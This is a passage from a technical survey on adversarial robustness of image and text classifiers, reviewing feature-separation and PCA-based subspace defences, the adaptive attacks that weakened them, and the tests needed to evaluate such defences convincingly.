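$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

If an attacker can lower yf(x) by 0.5 on every input, a feature whose average is 0.8 drops to 0.3 and remains useful, while one whose average is 0.3 drops to −0.2 and points to the wrong class. The weaker feature is useful but non-robust, and ordinary training does not penalise its use.

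To test whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. For one set, they paired each training image with an unrelated image, which they adjusted until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same final-layer features for both images. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they built the set using an ordinary network instead, a network trained on it was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness.

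"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a training set in which each image was perturbed slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different target class, then labelled with that class. The labels look wrong to a person, but a network trained on these images classified unperturbed test images well, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

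An image that nobody has altered still contains non-robust features, some of which may lie inside the clean subspace, so "clean" features are not necessarily robust. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), networks trained without non-robust features were less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural images.

Some adversarial examples do not use predictive features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these examples adversarial bugs and attribute them to blind spots in one particular network. To identify the bugs, they train four more networks that differ only in their random starting weights. An attack has probably manipulated predictive features if it changes the average output of these four networks about as much as switching to a clean image of the other class would. If the average output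 hardly changes, the example is a bug.

On CIFAR-10, weak attacks on an ordinary network often found bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used predictive features. Crawford and colleagues created examples designed not to fool other networks. Random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes restored the original label for 85.7% of these, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples. A defence could remove bugs without losing useful information, but removing predictive non-robust features would trade some of that information for robustness.

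Separating the two kinds of predictive feature is also harder than the original experiment suggested. When Crawford and colleagues repeated it with a perturbation budget of 8/255, ordinary training on the "robust" images gave 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the "robust" images still contained non-robust features.

### Information-bottleneck distillation

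Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, looked for the two kinds of feature inside an adversarially trained network. They studied the last convolutional layer, whose output consists of channels that each respond to a different pattern. Their method handles one image at a time:

1. It adds random noise to every channel, with a separate noise level for each.
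2. It adjusts the noise levels to keep the classification error low, with a penalty for moving too far from each channel's natural variation.
3. It calls a channel robust if its noise variance ends up above a threshold, and non-robust otherwise. The threshold is the largest natural variance of any channel.

A channel that tolerates a lot of noise should also tolerate an attack. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a PGD attack was 44.7% with all channels, 99.4% with only the robust ones and 20.6% with only the non-robust ones.

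A defender could not use this method, because it needs the correct label to adjust the noise and the clean image to choose the channels that it then applies to the attacked image. Even on clean images, the robust channels gave 99.9% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the whole network, so the choice of channels evidently supplies information about the label. Kim, Lee and Ro leave defences to future work.

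They also designed an attack that cut VGG-16's accuracy to 27.4% by strengthening the gradient through the non-robust channels. Strengthening it through the robust channels instead cut accuracy to 35.9%, so channels that tolerate random noise do not necessarily resist a deliberate perturbation.

### Feature separation and recalibration

A usable defence has to choose the features without knowing the label. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, train a small network to do this during adversarial training. For an intermediate set of features f, it produces a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, and splits f into

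$$f^+ = m \odot f, \qquad f^- = (1-m) \odot f ,$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. An auxiliary classifier provides the training signal. One loss trains it to predict the correct label from f⁺ and the most likely wrong label from f⁻, which pushes the mask to put misleading features into f⁻.

Instead of discarding f⁻, a second small network R adjusts it:

$$\tilde f^- = f^- + (1-m) \odot R(f^-).$$

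Another loss trains R so that the auxiliary classifier can predict the correct label from the adjusted features. The main network then continues with f⁺ + f̃⁻. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) is similar but separates features by spatial frequency. It repairs the high-frequency part, which attacks tend to target, and adds it back to the low-frequency part.

Kim, Cho and colleagues tested each stage on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18:

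| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.11% |
| With separation only | 44.96% |
| With recalibration only | 45.47% |
| With both | 46.41% |

Recalibrating all the features without separating them produces more than half of the gain, so the extra layers may matter as much as the separation. The two small networks add 1.26 million parameters to the original 11.17 million.

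The unwanted part, f⁻, contains useful information. Using only f⁻ gave 28.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, well above the 10% expected from guessing, even though training had pushed f⁻ towards wrong answers. After recalibration, f⁻ alone gave 44.52%. Using only f⁺ gave 45.82%, and adding the recalibrated f⁻ raised this by 0.6 percentage points.

Clean accuracy fell from 85.02% to 81.46%. Kim, Cho and colleagues explain that clean images contain no malicious features, so looking for them can destroy useful information. Their supplementary results show a smaller gain on CIFAR-100, where the share of images still classified correctly under all four of their white-box attacks rose from 22.46% to 22.95%.

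### Scaling features down

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, reran several modules, including the one by Kim, Cho and colleagues. That module raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points instead of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy by 0.7 points with ResNet-18 but lowered it by 1.4 with a larger network.

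Their own module, A3, neither removes nor repairs features. A learned mask selects some channels, and the module computes

$$s = \frac{\ln(1+a_{\text{selected}})}{\ln(1+a_{\text{all}})},$$

where a is the total magnitude of the features in those channels. It multiplies the selected channels by 1 − s and the others by s. If the selected channels hold 100 of a total magnitude of 1,000, then s is 0.67, so the module shrinks them to about a third of their size and the others to about two-thirds.

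During training, a second mode reverses the sign and amplifies the channels by 1 + s and 2 − s. The mask learns from losses that push the amplified features towards worse predictions than the attenuated ones. After training, the network uses only the attenuated features.

A3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 44.28% to 47.28%. Most of the gain came from training with the extra losses, because the trained network still reached 46.72% with the module switched off. Setting the selected channels to zero instead of attenuating them gave a slightly lower accuracy of 46.55%.

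Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 49.12% to 58.66%, three times the gain against AutoAttack. This suggests that part of the gain against PGD comes from A3 making PGD's search less effective.

### Evidence-based masks for multi-view data

Some classifiers combine several descriptions of the same object, called views, such as different kinds of measurement from one image. An attacker may be able to alter only one view. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses estimates of evidence to decide which features in each view to trust.

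For each of K classes, a network produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$. The belief in class k and the overall uncertainty are

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1).$$

With three classes and evidence of 7, 0 and 0, S is 10, the belief in the first class is 0.7 and the uncertainty is 0.3. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. Dempster's rule, a standard formula, combines the views and gives less weight to uncertain ones.

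The method has two stages. Wang, Duan and colleagues train an evidence network on a mixture of clean and attacked data, and then freeze it. They then train the rest of the classifier, which processes each view as follows:

1. The frozen network computes the evidence for each class.
2. A small network turns these K numbers into a mask with one value per feature.
3. The mask splits the view into a "clean" part and an "adversarial" part. As in the method of Kim, Cho and colleagues, training pushes the two parts towards the correct label and a wrong one.
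4. Another network repairs the adversarial part and adds it back.
5. The frozen network assesses the result, and a final set of weights reduces the influence of features that still seem unreliable.

The mask depends on the view only through K class totals, so two inputs with the same evidence receive the same mask, apart from random noise. It can learn which features usually matter for a class, but it cannot locate the features that an attacker has changed in a particular input. An attack that fools the evidence network could also produce the wrong mask.

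Wang, Duan and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, attacking one randomly chosen view with ten-step PGD. They compared it with eight other multi-view methods, four of which they retrained with adversarial training. The last column gives the best result from any other method.

| Dataset | Clean | Under attack | Best competitor under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 97.8% | 89.0% | 73.7% |
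| Scene | 74.4% | 48.7% | 42.7% |
| Leaves | 97.9% | 87.3% | 79.4% |
| NUS-WIDE | 46.7% | 29.8% | 28.8% |
| MSRC | 99.5% | 89.1% | 83.8% |
| Fashion | 99.0% | 91.2% | 90.7% |

The lead on PIE is large, but those on NUS-WIDE and Fashion are smaller than the variation between runs. The paper reports a lead of 7.6 points on MSRC, but this overlooks the strongest competitor, which had no adversarial training and trails by 5.2 points. Because the classifier could also rely on the other views, which the attack left untouched, the results do not show how well the mask would work alone.

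Removing the repair step lowered accuracy under attack by 3 to 7 points on the three datasets tested. Removing the separation step lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 5.4% on PIE, but only from 48.7% to 46.1% on Scene. The PIE result is worse than seven of the eight undefended competitors' results, so removing the separation step probably disrupted the rest of the method too.

### Removing the direction of the nearest other class

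An attack often moves an input's features towards another class. Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, try to weaken the part of the features that lies in that direction. For each training input, they find the example from a different class whose vector of class scores is closest to the input's. They aim to subtract the part of the input's scores z that points along the neighbour's scores z\*, then apply the classification loss to the result. They do this for both clean and attacked inputs.

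The usual formula for such a subtraction, with a strength λ, is

$$z - \lambda\,\frac{z^\top z^*}{\|z^*\|^2}\, z^* .$$

However, the paper's formula is

$$z - \lambda\,\frac{z^\top z^*}{\|z\|^2}\, z = \left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{z^\top z^*}{\|z\|^2}\right) z ,$$

which only rescales z. Take z = (3, 1), z\* = (1, 2) and λ = 1. The usual formula gives (2, −1), which widens the gap between the two scores from 2 to 3. The paper's formula gives (1.5, 0.5), which narrows it to 1 and leaves the direction unchanged.

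The theoretical argument uses the rescaling version. Singh and colleagues show that shrinking the scores reduces the last layer's Lipschitz constant, which they link to better robustness. But their experiments use λ = 0.001, which shrinks the scores by about 0.1% if the two score vectors are similar. The network can cancel this by making its weights 0.1% larger. Even if the code performs the usual subtraction, it removes only a thousandth of the component.

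On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the method reached 49.14% accuracy under AutoAttack. MART, the adversarial training method it builds on, reached 47.49%, and squeeze training, another variant, reached 50.50%. On CIFAR-100, the method did best, with 26.31%, followed by squeeze training with 25.61% and MART with 25.13%. The baseline figures come from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain some of these gaps.

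It is doubtful that the projection produced the improvement. Accuracy under PGD stayed between 54.14% and 54.82% as λ increased a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.1. Singh and colleagues do not report results with λ set to zero and everything else unchanged, which would be the most direct test.

### Where the training signal comes from

Unlike PCA, these methods need something to mark a feature as harmful:

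| Method | What counts as unwanted | Attacked inputs in training | Treatment of the unwanted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC bottleneck | Input details unrelated to the label | Optional | The network learns not to compute it |
| Information-bottleneck distillation | Channels that tolerate little noise | Yes | Masked out, for analysis only |
| Separation and recalibration | Features that support the likeliest wrong class | Yes | Repaired and returned |
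| A3 | Channels that do more harm when amplified | Yes | Scaled down |
| Evidence-based masks | Features with little evidence for the correct class | Yes | Repaired, then reweighted |
| Nearest-neighbour projection removal | Scores shared with the nearest example of another class | Yes | Subtracted, according to the description |

These methods use labels and attacked inputs, so they can act on harmful directions that a PCA projector has to keep because they lie inside the clean subspace. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), for example, trains its non-robust features to predict the correct label for a natural image and a wrong one for the adversarial version, while keeping the robust features similar for both.

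The drawback is that the separation depends on the attack used in training, usually PGD with a fixed budget. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as robust only against a stated set of perturbations. Crawford and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks resisted small perturbations well, but that an attacker with a budget of 32/255 could manipulate the predictive features the networks relied on.

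## Attackers who know the projection

An attacker who knows which directions a defence discards can avoid them. If the defence projects the input onto the clean subspace and the attack budget limits the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, any part of the perturbation outside that subspace uses up budget without affecting the prediction. The best perturbation therefore lies entirely inside the subspace, and the projection leaves it unchanged.

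Finding such a perturbation takes no special technique. If a classifier applies the projector P to its input x before computing the loss J, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\, J(Px) = P\,g ,$$

where g is the gradient of J at the projected input. Bhagoji and colleagues use this formula in their own attacks. Multiplying by P removes everything outside the subspace, so an ordinary ℓ2 gradient attack that runs through the projection searches only among changes that survive it.

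Suppose the projection P keeps only the first of two coordinates, and the loss gradient is g = (3, 4). An attacker who ignores the projection moves the input by (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and P removes the 0.8. An attacker who accounts for the projection moves the input the same distance, by (1, 0), and P keeps all of it. To a first approximation, the loss rises by 1.8 for the first attacker and by 3 for the second.

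Some defences resist attack by disrupting the gradient calculation. According to *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), gradient masking occurs when a white-box attack estimates a model's gradient incorrectly, which makes the model look more robust than it is. A linear projection has an exact derivative everywhere, so it does not mask the gradient. Bhagoji and colleagues claim only that their defence moves the nearest adversarial examples farther from clean inputs, and do not try to make them hard to find.

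Keeping the subspace secret would offer little protection. Carlini and Wagner distinguish an attacker who knows every parameter of a defence from one who knows only how the defender trained it. The second attacker can train a substitute model on similar data and attack that instead. Similar data should also give similar principal directions, so the attacker could estimate the subspace too. Uddin and colleagues needed only eight clean inputs to estimate a subspace well enough to remove triggers outside it.

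### PCA on the input

Bhagoji and colleagues tested their defence on MNIST digits against attackers who knew the projection and attackers who didn't. They measured the share of correctly classified digits that a perturbation of a given ℓ2 length could push into a wrong class. Their linear classifier kept 80 of the 784 principal components. Their neural network, which had two fully connected hidden layers of 100 units, kept 40.

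| Classifier | Attacker knows the projection | Perturbation length | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 0.5 | 99% | 2% |
| Linear | Yes | 0.5 | 99% | 20% |
| Neural network | Yes | 1.0 | 65% | 30% |
| Neural network | Yes | 1.5 | 90% | 64% |

Knowing the projection made the attack on the linear classifier ten times as successful, and the gap widened for longer perturbations. An attacker who knew the projection needed a perturbation of length 0.95 to fool the classifier on half the digits, whereas an attacker who didn't know it succeeded on only 3.4% at a length of 1.0.

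The projection protected the neural network less. It roughly halved the attack's success rate at a perturbation length of 1.0, but the attacker could still fool the network on 90% of the digits with a perturbation 44% longer than the undefended network required (2.16 instead of 1.5). Clean accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.7%.

Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a softer version that keeps every principal coordinate but multiplies each by its variance, which makes the low-variance directions much smaller relative to the others. Under a one-step gradient attack of length 1.5, this version reduced attack success from 72% to 34%, while the projection reduced it to 39%. The softer version also had slightly higher clean accuracy, at 97.3%. The defence therefore seems to work by discouraging the classifier from relying on low-variance directions, which does not require removing them completely.

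Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence with 26 fully connected networks that kept between 9 and 784 components. For each network, they searched for the shortest perturbations that produced a chosen wrong digit and averaged their lengths. The network that kept 25 components was the hardest to attack, and the perturbations that fooled it were nearly three times as long as those for the network that kept all 784. Networks with fewer than 25 components were less accurate on clean digits.

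These results confirm that the projection helps a fully connected network. But an ordinary convolutional network without the projection was more accurate (99.5%) and harder to attack than even the network with 25 components, so changing the architecture would have been a better defence than adding the projection.

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position of an image, so they cannot work on a list of principal components, which has no spatial layout. To test PCA with the architecture held fixed, Carlini and Wagner used a variant that Bhagoji and colleagues had described but not adopted. It projects the image onto the leading components, converts the result back into an image and feeds it to a convolutional network. With at least 25 components, the network was 99% accurate, but it was no harder to attack than the same kind of network without the projection.

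Bhagoji and colleagues had themselves found only a marginal improvement on a convolutional network. They suggest that PCA removes some of the local detail that convolutional layers use. Convolutional networks may also have less of the weakness that the projection repairs. In a fully connected network, the weights on MNIST's blank border pixels stay close to their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. A convolutional network applies the same filters to the border and to the strokes of the digit, so training adjusts all of the filter weights.

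### PCA on hidden layers

Principal components of hidden features might separate clean and adversarial inputs better than those of raw pixels. Li and Li proposed a detector based on this idea in 2016. It runs PCA on each convolutional layer's output, passes the result to that layer's linear classifier, and accepts an image only if every classifier accepts it. On ImageNet, the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial images without rejecting any clean ones.

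Carlini and Wagner tested the detector on MNIST and CIFAR with a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, and even trained the detector on examples from that attack. The first classifier detected 62% of the adversarial MNIST images but also rejected 37% of the clean ones. On CIFAR, the figures were 56% and 40%. Because an image has to pass every layer's classifier, false alarms accumulated, and the complete detector rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR images.

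Detection is a different task from projection, and Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the ImageNet experiment. But the original success evidently depended on the attack, the dataset or both. An attacker can sometimes produce features that look normal within a subspace without knowing about the subspace.

### Sparse Fourier projection and matrix estimation

Later designers tested their defences more carefully, often with attacks they described as adaptive. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 published defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the reported figure. Two of the 13 resemble subspace projection.

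Bafna and colleagues (2018) designed a defence against attackers who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. It keeps only the spatial frequencies with the largest coefficients in an image, then classifies the reconstructed image. Unlike PCA, which uses the same components for every image, it chooses the frequencies separately for each one. Bafna and colleagues reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues considered this result implausible, because changing 25 pixels is enough to alter the digit that people see.

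The original test prepared adversarial images against the undefended classifier and then passed them through the reconstruction step. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that step as a differentiable function and attacked the combined model. Their attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network, so the defence added essentially no robustness. The fixed-projection experiment of Zheng and colleagues may have the same flaw as the original test.

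*ME-Net* (2019) describes the other defence, which treats an image as a matrix, deletes pixels at random and estimates the missing values by assuming that the original matrix has low rank. One version estimates them by discarding small singular values. The classifier is trained on ten such reconstructions of each image, each made after deleting different pixels.

The reconstruction step has no useful derivative, so the designers' attack used a standard workaround. It ran the real defence to make predictions, but computed gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the singular-value version kept 35% accuracy under this attack, and 50% with adversarial training added.

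The random deletions still made each gradient unreliable, so Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at every step. This cut the two accuracies to 15% and 32%. The same network achieves over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding the defence made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used in training was probably too weak to find the worst perturbations for this defence.

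Projection onto a low-rank set may have contributed little. For CIFAR-10 images, the output of the singular-value version was nearly identical to the image after pixels were deleted from it. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the classifier after removing its deletion and reconstruction steps, it kept about 10% accuracy. Most of the remaining robustness therefore came from training on damaged images.

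### A task that suits projection

Projection has had more success in one-class novelty detection, where a model trained on a single class has to recognise inputs from outside that class. The usual model is an autoencoder, which should reconstruct normal images well and novel ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as a novelty score. An attacker tries to raise the error for normal images and lower it for novel ones.

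Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, apply two PCA steps to the compressed features, which form a small grid with many channels at each position. The first step keeps one direction across the channels, leaving a single number at each position. The second keeps eight directions across the positions, so eight numbers describe the whole image. The model then maps these numbers back to the original feature dimensions and reconstructs the image. Lo and colleagues update the principal directions as the network learns and combine the method with adversarial training.

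The metric is the probability that a novel image scores higher than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows results under PGD, except for the last column, which shows the full method's results on clean images. MVTec-AD contains photographs of products with and without defects, and ShanghaiTech contains surveillance video.

| Dataset | Undefended | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and PCA | Clean, full method |
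|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.706 | 0.973 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.613 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.246 | 0.577 |
| MVTec-AD | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.243 | 0.638 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.223 | 0.498 |

PCA improved on adversarial training on all five datasets, but only the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST detectors remained better than chance under attack. On the other three, the attacked detectors usually scored normal images as more novel than novel ones. The attack budget for MNIST was also fairly small, at 25/255, about a third of the 0.3 that Tramèr and colleagues used.

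Lo and colleagues also designed two attacks against their defence, each adding a term to the objective of plain PGD. One term favours perturbations that change little when projected, so that PCA removes little of them. The other pushes the projected features as far as possible from their clean values. Both attacks were weaker than plain PGD, and giving the extra terms more weight weakened them further. This is modest evidence of robustness, because plain PGD already optimised through the projection and the extra terms mostly diverted the optimisation from the reconstruction error. Tramèr and colleagues advise against adding such terms unless a simpler attack fails.

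Lo and colleagues attribute the improvement over adversarial training to the task, since a novelty detector only has to preserve information about the normal class. If that class is the digit 8, the projection makes the model reconstruct every input as something like an 8. This loss of information helps detection, because a 3 reconstructed as an 8 has a large error. To keep the error low, an attacker would have to make the 3 itself look more like an 8.

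A classifier has to preserve the differences between classes, and the same method made one classifier worse. Lo and colleagues inserted the PCA steps before the last layer of a ResNet-18 and trained the network adversarially on CIFAR-10. They tested it with PGD at 8/255 and varied the number of directions kept across the channels.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 83.3% | 51.2% |
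| With PCA, 1 direction | 36.0% | 30.6% |
| With PCA, 8 directions | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| With PCA, 64 directions | 72.7% | 48.3% |

Using more directions improved the classifier's accuracy under attack, but in novelty detection on MNIST it lowered the score under attack from 0.706 with one direction to 0.557 with 64.

The ResNet experiment is close to a gradient-based test of the idea behind Zheng and colleagues' layer, and its result is negative. But the methods differ in important ways. Lo and colleagues also compress the features across positions, which probably removes useful information, and they use no reconstruction loss or independence penalty for the classifier.

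### What a convincing test needs

Recent papers largely agree on the basic requirements for testing a defence. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists gradient masking, badly configured attacks and a narrow choice of attacks as common reasons for overestimating a defence. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) adds that the attacker must be free to change strategy in response to the defence. For a learned subspace defence, meeting these requirements means running five tests.

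The most important attack uses gradients through the whole defended model, including the projection. For text, the attacker can use gradients to choose promising word substitutions and then check them on the real model. HotFlip, a 2018 white-box attack on text classifiers, would be a natural starting point.

The tester should also check that the gradients are usable. A linear projection does not mask them, but another part of the model might. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, some networks were so confident that their gradients were rounded to exactly zero by the computer's limited numerical precision, and changing the attack's loss function solved the problem. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the computed slope of the loss in ten random directions with the slope measured by moving the input slightly forwards and backwards along each one. Close agreement means the gradient is correct near that input,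 but an attack that follows it could still get stuck. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds no single procedure that detects masking in every kind of system.

A separate attack should directly target the subspace to measure how much an attacker can do with the residual perturbation alone. Tramèr and colleagues describe a suitable technique that perturbs the attacked input until its features match those of a clean input from another class. It succeeded every time against one CIFAR-10 defence that classified images using another network's features.

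Against the layer of Zheng and colleagues, the attacker would only have to match the r compressed numbers. With a clean text x\* from another class, the attack would search for an acceptable rewording x′ that minimises

$$\| W_1 h(x') - W_1 h(x^*) \|_2 .$$

If this distance reaches zero, the head gives x′ the same scores as x\*, whatever the discarded features contain. Matching five numbers should be easier than matching 768, though adversarial training can make this kind of attack harder.

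An attack restricted to a subspace is not always the strongest one. The ME-Net paper reports that an attack that projected its gradient onto a low-rank subspace did worse than the ordinary attack. Testers should therefore run several attacks and count an input as robust only if every attack on it fails.

Black-box attacks help check white-box results. If an attacker without gradients does better than one with them, the gradients are probably misleading. *Keep It Real* (2025) found this pattern in a defence that compresses and reconstructs images. It resisted attacks that used its true gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks that used approximate gradients. Two other compression defences, which produced more realistic images, lost little accuracy under the same attacks. Against one of these, the attack using true gradients was the strongest or a close second,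 as expected when gradients are not misleading.

Black-box tests alone are not enough, because a defence can make their results misleading too. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence that deliberately distorts the scores an attacker sees. The distortion has a fixed direction for each input, so the attacker cannot remove it by averaging repeated queries. A projection layer could unintentionally have a similar effect through the miscalibration that Raina and colleagues studied.

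The comparison also needs a baseline with the same architecture, training time and adversarial training, but no projection. The PCA defence looked useful until Carlini and Wagner tried it on a convolutional network, and ME-Net looked useful until Tramèr and colleagues compared it with adversarial training alone. For a learned layer, a second baseline sets r equal to the full feature dimension. This keeps the extra layers and losses but lets every feature through, so any remaining improvement cannot come from discarding directions.

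The final requirement is to repeat the strongest attack at several values of the subspace dimension r. If the protection comes from discarding directions, accuracy under attack should rise as r falls, at least until the layer loses information about the classes. Lo and colleagues found this trend for novelty detection and the reverse for classification.

The table shows which of these tests the three main learned or PCA-based methods have had.

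| Test | PCA on inputs (Bhagoji and colleagues) | Trained layer (Zheng and colleagues) | PCA for novelty detection (Lo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack through the defended model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attack aimed at the subspace | Yes, since ℓ2 gradients stay inside it | No | Partly, through an extra loss term |
| Black-box attack | Only with examples made for other models | Yes, three text attacks | Only with examples made for another model |
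| Equally trained baseline | Yes, including a convolutional network | Partly | Yes |
| Several dimensions under attack | Yes | Yes, with TextFooler only | Yes |

The baseline for the trained layer is only partial because removing the layer also removed two of the three losses. Zheng and colleagues use gradients to perturb word vectors during training, but report no accuracy under a gradient attack at test time. Such a test would take little extra work, because their layer is linear and BERT is differentiable with respect to its word vectors. The results would not be directly comparable with the TextFooler figures, since perturbed vectors need not correspond to real words. But running the same attack on a model trained without the layer would show whether the layer still helps when the attacker can compute gradients through it.
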